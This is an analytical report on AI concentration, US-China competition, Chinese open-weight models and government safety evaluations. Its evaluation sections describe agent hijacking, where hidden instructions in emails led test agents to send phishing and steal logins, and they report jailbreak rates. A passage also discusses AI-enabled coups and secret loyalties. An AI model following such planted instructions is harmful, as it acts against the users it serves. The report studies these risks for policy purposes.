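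Anthropic's contract with the US Defense Department barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It denied any interest in the two barred uses but objected to a supplier setting limits on it. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, but Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

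Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. Segal describes the move as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. He notes that the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel one under a different law.

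Foreign customers could draw opposite conclusions from this dispute. Anthropic openly resisted its government and won at least a temporary victory in court, and an American supplier is more likely than a Chinese one to be able to do either. But the government also threatened to compel the company and tried to damage its business when it refused. A supplier risk profile should include both the company's resistance and the government's pressure.

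### The safety risks of concentration

Critics of concentration make several claims about safety that depend on different evidence. One is that concentration creates a single point of failure, a danger the first International AI Safety Report also raised. In October 2025 an accidental fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day. A widely used AI model can also fail without going offline, by making the same mistake for thousands of organisations. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when employers share one hiring algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method.

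Three independent American AI suppliers should be about as resistant to technical faults as three suppliers on different continents. But the American suppliers share a legal risk, because one US government order could stop all three at once. The narrowest point in the supply of AI, however, is a Taiwanese company. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

Another claim is that too few outsiders can check the leading models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of the training data for several of their largest models. This makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results or verify safety claims. Secrecy causes this problem more directly than concentration does, since twenty companies in twenty countries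 could all keep their models closed. Concentration makes it worse mainly because an evaluator who annoys one of a handful of companies may lose access to a large part of the field.

The most serious claim is that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that this could happen because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. It argues that the danger would be greatest if a few people had exclusive access to the most capable systems, or could build secret loyalties into systems that others used. Segal warns that laboratories with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power. These scenarios assume systems well beyond present ones, so the case for them is mostly theoretical.

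The dispute with the Pentagon hints at how power might be balanced between firms and the state. A company that controls an essential model can refuse to let its government misuse it. But Anthropic's refusal had limited force because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Competition made the government less dependent on one company's approval, which protects it from an unreasonable company but also makes it harder for a company to restrain an unreasonable government.

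### The case for few developers and an American lead

Some people who worry about dangerous AI see advantages in concentration. Governments can oversee five companies more easily than five hundred, because they know where the companies are, can send inspectors, and can hold named executives responsible. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is a good target for regulation because large data centres are easy to detect, governments can count chips and deny them to particular users, and few companies make chips. California's 2025 frontier AI law already takes this approach, applying to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a level that few companies can afford.

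This argument is strong for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability but weaker for later ones. If open-weight models reach the same level four to ten months afterwards, regulators could use that time to repair vulnerable software or screen orders for dangerous biological materials, but closely supervising the original developer would not stop the capability from spreading.

Concentration makes it easier for the United States to regulate frontier developers, but the government must also be willing to do so, and Trump has repeatedly opposed new rules. If a few companies become essential to the government's military and economic plans, officials may be reluctant to restrain them. Other governments do not gain the same powers from this concentration. A European regulator can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it cannot search an office in San Francisco.

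Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead over China would let the United States slow down for safety work at the most dangerous stage, while a close race would not. But TIME, citing Epoch AI, reported that Chinese language models had lagged American ones by only seven months on average. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August would have used up about a fifteenth of that lead.

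The larger difficulty is that the American lead over China doesn't belong to any one company. If the best American model is seven months ahead of the best Chinese one but only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, no American company can slow down for long without falling behind the others.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with AI that companies in other countries build and control. Their laws are indirect evidence of how they see this position, since a law reflects both what worries a government and what it thinks it can achieve. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how models are used, through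 its market, its regional standing or its regulation. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral trains general-purpose models in France and Cohere does so in Canada, though both use less compute than the study's threshold for the frontier.

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. The prohibitions addressed uses nearly four times as often as capabilities.

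Existing duties fall mainly on the organisations that use, buy or distribute AI, such as banks and online platforms. This is a reasonable response to dependence, because a government can fine a local bank for using a model carelessly but cannot license or tax the company that trained it. The drawback is that regulators often become involved only after the model has reached the public. The jurisdictions that did look at models themselves mostly set up bodies to study them, and almost none of those bodies had the power to act on their findings.

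Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study, and Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several members of the G7. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that domestic regulation by middle powers does little to constrain frontier developers and is now counterproductive. He cites the repeated delays to the EU's AI Act and the political difficulty of enforcing it against those developers. In his view, international agreements will not work either, because they cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. He advises middle powers to concentrate on how organisations use AI, and warns that they risk ending up on a "permanent periphery", with much of AI's disruption and few of its profits.

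There is a similar disagreement about the EU, which has the largest market in the group. One side argues that the AI Act will have little effect abroad, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and only add documentation for Europe. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code may follow it worldwide.

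Officials have expressed worry more openly. Semafor reported fears in Europe of becoming dependent on both the United States and China, and quoted the EU's digital commissioner describing AI capabilities as "strategic assets". Segal writes that the EU, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to become strong in at least one part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres, so they depend less on either power. He doubts many will succeed if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of money and electricity.

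American AI developers also depend on foreign companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips use. The Netherlands and South Korea could in principle disrupt American developers' chip supply, although US export controls and their own reliance on American protection make this unlikely.

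A government could act in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, by requiring risk assessments, evaluating every model, prohibiting dangerous uses and recording every incident, and its hospitals could still suddenly lose their AI supplier. Preparing for that takes money more than AI safety rules, because the country has to pay for a second supplier, computers under local control, and staff who can still do the work without the model.

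## The scale of Chinese AI deployment

A hospital or ministry that wants to depend less on American AI can run an open-weight model, and many of the most popular ones now come from China. "Chinese AI deployment" can refer to AI services used in China, services that Chinese companies operate for users elsewhere, or Chinese open-weight models that developers anywhere download and run themselves. The Chinese government has far more power over the services than over the downloaded models, so figures for the two are best reported separately.

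### Use inside China

CNNIC, the Chinese body that publishes official internet statistics, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, about 43% of the population. A year earlier it had counted 249 million. The government also wants AI in factories, schools and public offices. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers six areas, including industry, consumer goods and government. The plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It does not explain how officials should measure penetration, so a factory with one AI-equipped camera might count as much as one that AI largely runs.

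These numbers are a poor measure of risk to other countries. A failure in a Chinese hospital's AI system mainly harms patients in China and doesn't directly affect foreign hospitals that use no Chinese AI. Domestic use matters abroad mostly because it gives Chinese developers revenue and experience, which help them improve the models they export.

### Chinese and American services abroad

Outside China, American language-model services are used far more than Chinese ones. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), by Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans of RAND, compares the services by website visits. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but by August American services had 93% of visits. Website visits are only a rough guide to use because they leave out phone apps and software that calls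 a model directly.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. That is more than CNNIC had counted for all generative AI in China. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app the same month. Neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China.

Chinese services have a much larger share of the market in some countries than they do worldwide. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and based its estimates partly on its own data. OpenAI does not serve Belarus, Cuba or Russia, so DeepSeek's success there is partly due to the absence of American competition. Alibaba also sells its Qwen models through its cloud business to companies in Southeast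 Asia and Africa (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

### Open-weight models and the 70% claim

A *derivative* is a model made by adapting an existing one, called its base. For example, AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen. The common claim that about 70% of the derivatives on Hugging Face have Chinese bases is correct only in a narrow sense.

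The figure matches a result in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 open language models. Chinese bases accounted for 70% of new derivatives of these models in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. The report counts only derivatives with more than five downloads and excludes copies that people had merely repackaged to run on their own computers. Qwen alone accounted for 69% of the new derivatives. February may have been unusually strong because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and the report puts Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more. A Stanford analysis found a Chinese share of 63% for September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

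The Chinese share of all existing derivatives is probably lower. An August 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. It put Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta, so Qwen had about half the combined total for the three. Including other Chinese families would not raise the Chinese share much, since Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports only about 6,000 derivatives of DeepSeek in early 2026.

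The number of Qwen derivatives depends on what counts as a derivative. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's August figure. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

Estimates of download share vary even more. In the Stanford analysis, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the American share of 15.8%. Both national shares are low because individuals and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) looked only at recent popular models and found a Chinese share of more than 45%.

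| Source | What it measures | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford analysis, reported by The Decoder | Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads in the year before March 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | Downloads of recent popular models in 2025 | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | All downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
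| Lambert and Brand | New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | 70% |
| Lambert and Brand | Text processed by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% |

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies. Its figure measures actual use, but only among open models and only by OpenRouter's customers.

Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so download counts don't measure the number of users. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds hundreds of downloads a month, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one. Rai reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand counted about 154 million in February 2026, which at the same rate would be less than 1 billion in six months. The two figures probably cover different sets of models,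 and downloads may also have grown quickly after February.

About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much less capable than frontier models. Newer American models also did well among the larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times Lambert and Brand's download target for models of their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell short of theirs.

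### When scale becomes a safety concern

A model's popularity becomes a safety concern when many users are exposed to the same weakness, send their data to the same country, or get answers that reflect the same political constraints.

Derivatives can inherit a weakness because their makers usually change only a small part of the base model's behaviour. If the base model follows malicious instructions hidden in emails, a customer service assistant built on it may too. The base model's developer can release a better version but cannot update existing derivatives, so each derivative's maker has to notice the problem and fix it. Further training can also introduce new weaknesses. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. They tested American models, so this problem is not specific to Chinese ones.

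In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 normally produced seriously vulnerable code in 19% of tests, but in 27% when the prompt described the software as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not explain the result. It suggested that political training might have had an unintended effect on coding, and did not claim that anyone had planted the behaviour. Assessors should therefore test a derivative on the task it will perform, even if that task has nothing to do with politics.

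According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads of the app in February and later found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without users' consent. The CLOUD Act raises a similar concern about government access to data held by American services.

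Users who run the weights on their own servers largely avoid both the data problem and the risk of a cut-off. As an example of American export controls, Rai mentions a brief ban in summer 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. A similar Chinese ban could stop foreigners from getting the next version of Qwen, but not from using the copies they already had.

Downloading a model removes only some of its political constraints. *Wired* found in January 2025 that DeepSeek's app sometimes began to answer a sensitive question and then deleted the answer. That kind of filter is software outside the model, so a downloaded copy doesn't include it. The effects of training remain in the weights, though users can sometimes reduce them with more training. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

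| Concern | Service run by the Chinese developer | Weights on the user's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches China | Yes | No, unless other software sends it |
| The supplier can change or withdraw the model | Yes | No, but the user may get no further updates |
| Weaknesses in the weights | Remain, but the developer can fix them for everyone | Remain until the user fixes them |
| Political constraints | From both training and outside filters | From training only |
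| The developer's safety filters and monitoring | Present if the developer uses them | Absent |

The last row shows a disadvantage of self-hosting, because a developer can block a user who asks its service for help with a cyberattack but cannot stop someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model. This applies equally to American and Chinese open-weight models.

### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

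The most detailed government comparison of Chinese and American models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights itself (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so its results describe the models rather than DeepSeek's app.

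The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also compared costs on 13 benchmarks and found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini.

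The security tests are more relevant to the spread of flaws. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent act against its user. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents using R1-0528, which was DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

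*Jailbreaking* means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A criminal could retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals anyway, so this result matters most for businesses that offer an unmodified model to the public. Hijacking is the more serious finding for a company that gives an AI agent access to its email, because it harms users who have done nothing wrong.

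CAISI also measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. iHLS reports that the test used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as the American models. The rates for V3.1 were still fairly low. Ticong puts them at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

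NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000%, or about elevenfold, since January 2025. The starting point was low because R1 made DeepSeek famous only that month.

### Later evaluations

CAISI's later evaluations show large differences between Chinese models. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. But they suggest that someone using the model in Spanish may encounter much less political bias than someone using it in Chinese.

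CAISI's cost finding changed when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI said it chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that performed about as well on public benchmarks without costing much more per unit of text.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) showed that Chinese models are not always easy to hijack. CAISI used the best of 31 public attacks for each of several tasks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used an automated system to look for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the test but fewer than the closed American models.

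GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak. But in ten longer tasks that stated no malicious purpose, it never refused to develop working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI checked whether the biology answers were detailed but not whether they were accurate, so the test does not show how much they would help someone build a weapon.

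Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and the British institute judged it able to attack small, weakly defended businesses if someone gave it initial access. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 fully exploited any of 41 software flaws, while the leading American models exploited 20. The American models had more dangerous capabilities, but their developers could still restrict access to them.

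### Objections to the evaluations

The choice of comparison models affects the results. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford argues that CAISI should have included other open models, such as Meta's Llama and the French company Mistral's models, because open models generally have fewer safety layers. The 2025 evaluation did include one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which Hartford says is also easy to jailbreak. MeriTalk notes that xAI's Grok was missing, and Tom's Hardware notes that DeepSeek released V3.2 the week the report came out, too late to be tested.

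Earlier research supports Hartford's point about open models. In January 2025, researchers from the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to jailbreak several models with 50 harmful requests. They succeeded 100% of the time with DeepSeek R1, 96% with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% with OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and 26% with OpenAI's o1-preview. On this evidence, weak safeguards were a problem with particular developers, some of them American, and a model's country of origin was a poor guide to its security.

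The problem is greater in the GLM-5.2 evaluation, where all the American models in the security and safeguard tests were closed. They also had the extra filters that customers normally get, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards from their training. CAISI disclosed this and explained that it wanted to match what users would get if they hosted the Chinese models themselves. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between the two, but it cannot separate the effect of Chinese development from the effect of open weights.

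CAISI's national interest is another reason for caution. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and its tasks include securing American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) drew attention to the report's term "adversary AI". CAISI also tested whether models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, but not whether they repeated misleading claims by the US government, which would be the equivalent test for American models.

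These objections do not make the measurements wrong. CAISI later published results that favoured Chinese models, including V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also fixed its benchmarks before testing V4, so it could not choose them to suit the results. Other researchers can download the same weights and repeat many of the tests, though not the private ones. The official interpretation deserves more doubt. Hartford notes that the 2025 evaluation found no evidence that DeepSeek's models steal data or behave maliciously.

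### Political bias in Chinese and American models

Independent research confirms that Chinese models avoid political subjects more often than American models do. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3%. Users can see a refusal, but an answer that omits an important fact can mislead them more easily, because those who don't know the subject have no reason to look further.

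American models have political biases too. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then judge how favourable each description was. The results differed between Western and Chinese models, and also among Western ones. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models, most of them American. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as left-leaning on many questions.

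These studies measure different things, so they do not show which country's models are more biased overall. A question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre tests whether a model will state facts that a government suppresses, while a question about American tax policy tests how it handles a disagreement among voters.

The state's role also differs. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to block content that could undermine state power. In the United States, political bias comes mostly from companies' choices and training data. In July 2025, for example, xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. But the US government has begun to apply pressure too. A presidential order that month required federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality,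 and a company might change its model for everyone to keep government customers.

China's content rules are not interference in the strict sense when they govern services at home. If they affect foreign users through downloaded weights, that is interference only in the broad sense. It would be interference in the strict sense if the Chinese government ordered developers to keep political constraints in exported models to influence people abroad.

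### Chinese safety rules and commitments

Chinese developers work under binding national rules, even where their safeguards are weak. Since August 2023, the rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Services that can influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

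The document lists 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy violations, unreliable advice and threats to political order. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for a chatbot before release. The Chinese tests concentrate on what a model writes, so a model could pass them and still be easy to hijack through an email. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their services to the public in mainland China. If a foreign developer downloads Qwen, the model's maker is subject to Chinese oversight, but no Chinese regulator will check the product the developer builds with it.

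In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed voluntary commitments through a Chinese industry alliance to test their models, protect data and study frontier risks. Zhipu had already signed international commitments alongside American companies at a summit in Seoul that May. DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* included safety tests of R1. It rated the model itself as moderately safe and reported better results with an outside filter, which people who download the weights do not get.

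The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D-minus. Among the American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C-plus, and Meta and xAI a D. The index gives credit for published policies and test results, which may disadvantage Chinese companies if they report more to regulators than to the public. But foreign users cannot see what a company tells a Chinese regulator. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results but none for cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so users abroad had to rely on outside testers such as CAISI.

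## Should geopolitical interference be a separate category?

Outside testers such as CAISI can measure how easily an attacker hijacks a model, but not how likely a government is to order the model's developer to withdraw it. Whether AI safety needs a separate category for the second risk depends partly on the category's purpose. Some lists of risks are meant to help assessors add up probabilities, while others are meant to make someone responsible for each risk, and a category that helps with one purpose can hinder the other.

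The case for a separate category has four premises:

1. Some harms occur even if every AI system involved passes its safety tests.
2. Testing models cannot reveal the causes of these harms.
3. The remedies belong to different bodies from those that make models safe.
4. Risks without a category go unmeasured, and nobody takes responsibility for them.

### Harms without a failed test

Suppose a model that sorts hospital referrals has passed every test of accuracy and security. If a foreign government orders the supplier to withdraw it, referrals pile up and some patients wait too long. The harm comes from losing the model, so more testing would not have prevented it.

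One objection to a separate category is that losing access to a foreign AI model is a matter for ordinary emergency planning. Hospitals also face power cuts, bankrupt suppliers and shortages of imported drugs, and nobody calls these AI risks. The evidence of harm is also thin, since the clearest documented cut-offs involved email and office services rather than AI models.

The comparison with power cuts also supports counting geopolitical interference as an AI safety risk. Hospitals keep generators because a safe electrical system includes a plan for when the power fails, and a safe AI system could reasonably include a plan for losing the model. The supplier's government could also have a hosted model altered without the hospital noticing, a danger that electricity does not pose. Interference is therefore a safety risk where losing or altering the model would hurt someone, but not where it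 would only harm a business, as when an advertising agency loses its chatbot.

### Causes that testing cannot find

An evaluator could question a model extensively without learning whether its supplier's government is about to impose sanctions, because the evidence for that is in laws, ownership records and diplomatic relations.

Misuse also depends on motives that testing a model cannot reveal. A test can show that a model will help write malware, but not how many criminals want that help. AI safety still deals with misuse largely by testing models, so hidden motives do not by themselves justify a new category. But a misuse test shows roughly how much help a criminal could get, and the developer can reduce that help with better safeguards. Test results cannot be used to limit the damage from a cut-off in this way, because making a model safer does not make it harder for a government to withdraw.

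The objection is stronger against including rivalry in the category. If a developer skips a test because it fears a foreign competitor, another evaluator can run the test and find the flaw without knowing why the developer skipped it. The flaw is an ordinary technical one, although the motive matters for preventing the next case.

### Who can provide the remedy

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based on the measures that could reduce them. By that principle, interference should be a separate category if it needs different measures, and it often does. For example, a developer can retrain a model that gives dangerous advice but cannot repeal a sanctions law. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly suggests that the useful measures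 against a war that grows out of an AI race concern relations between countries more than the development of AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an essay on AI policy in Africa, argues that existing regulation can partly manage the risks of systems already in use, but that national parliaments and presidents cannot govern structural risks on their own.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that international rules would need a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance, and political means of punishing violations. AI evaluators could help most with monitoring, and the rest is work for governments.

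Expert opinion suggests that the division is less clear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 AI risk specialists. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For most of the 24 risks in the survey, the specialists gave the highest responsibility to the same two groups, developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors". On average, they also estimated that ordinary, cost-effective measures by companies and governments would reduce the chance of racing causing a catastrophe within five years from about 17% to 7%. If these groups can reduce the risk this much with ordinary measures, a separate category may not be necessary.

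But "governance actors" covers governments, regulators and standards bodies, which have very different powers. A regulator can inspect a company in its own country, but it cannot negotiate with a foreign state and would struggle to restrain the government it works for. The survey also did not define the cost-effective measures precisely, so some participants may have been imagining international agreements. Saeri and colleagues note that competitive dynamics cross borders while most legislation does not. They warn of an "accountability sink", where so many organisations share responsibility that none acts on it. The case for different remedies is therefore strong when a foreign state acts, but weaker when a developer rushes, because the developer's own regulator could limit that.

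### What a category achieves

The claim that a risk needs a category before anyone will deal with it is the weakest of the four, because two relevant categories already exist and companies ignore them. The MIT AI Risk Repository has categories for competitive dynamics and power centralisation, and the Delphi specialists had put both among the five most severe risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, looked for acknowledgements of the repository's 24 risks in 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. None of the top 100 acknowledged either risk, while 41% acknowledged discrimination.

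This silence is only weak evidence that companies neglect the risk. They can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and a food manufacturer has little reason to discuss an AI race in its annual report. The sample also left out several leading AI developers because it contained only publicly traded companies. But the result shows that including a risk on a well-known list does not make large companies discuss it.

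The pattern in American government documents is similar. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 federal documents on AI with the same 24 risks. The documents paid more attention to robustness, system security and governance than to most socioeconomic risks, the group that includes racing and power centralisation. Hung and colleagues caution that this does not prove a lack of governance, because general laws outside their collection may cover the same dangers. In the case of interference, for example, European governments assessed Huawei under telecommunications security rules, without needing an AI category.

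A separate category still has some value because it makes a risk easier to measure. Saeri and colleagues could count how many companies mentioned racing only because the repository had defined it. But a government or company also has to make someone responsible for the risk.

### Double counting

A new category can also make an assessment less accurate if it leads assessors to count the same accident twice. The following numbers are invented to show how this happens.

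Suppose the probability of an AI race between two countries in the next ten years is 0.6. The probability of a serious accident in that period is 0.05 if they race and 0.02 if they do not. The total probability of an accident is then:

(0.6 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0.02) = 0.030 + 0.008 = 0.038

Of 1,000 such decades, 600 would have a race, and 30 of those would have an accident. Of the 400 without a race, 8 would have an accident, which makes 38 in all. If there were never a race, only 20 of the 1,000 decades would have an accident, so the race accounts for the other 18, or a probability of 0.018.

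An assessor who lists accidents at 0.038 and then adds rivalry as a separate risk of 0.018 gets a total of 0.056. This is almost 50% too high, because the 0.038 already includes the accidents caused by the race. Listing rivalry at 0.030, the probability of a race followed by an accident, would overstate the total even more, because 0.012 of that comes from accidents that would have happened without the race.

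The assessor can avoid the error by listing accidents once, at 0.038, and noting that the race accounts for 0.018 of that, or about 47%. The note shows how much preventing the race could reduce the risk, and adding it doesn't change the total. Separate entries of 0.020 for accidents and 0.018 for rivalry would also add up correctly, but a regulator who read only the accident entry would see little more than half of the accident risk.

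All this assumes that the race causes the extra accidents. A technical breakthrough might both start a race and make AI more dangerous. Some of the 18 accidents would then be due to the breakthrough, and preventing the race would not prevent them.

Rivalry can also make an accident worse after it has happened. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) follow the philosopher Toby Ord and also count anything that reduces people's ability to respond to a catastrophe as a risk factor. Suppose an accident normally costs $10 billion, but $15 billion during a race because the two governments hide information from each other. The expected loss is then $530 million, compared with $200 million if there were never a race. The race now accounts for 62% of the expected loss, but only 47% of the probability of an accident.

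A reader could easily double-count risks in the Delphi results. On average, the specialists gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new measures, and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. But the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so a catastrophe caused by a dangerous system that a developer had rushed out could count towards both figures. Saeri and colleagues did not add the percentages, and they warned that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They also noted that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

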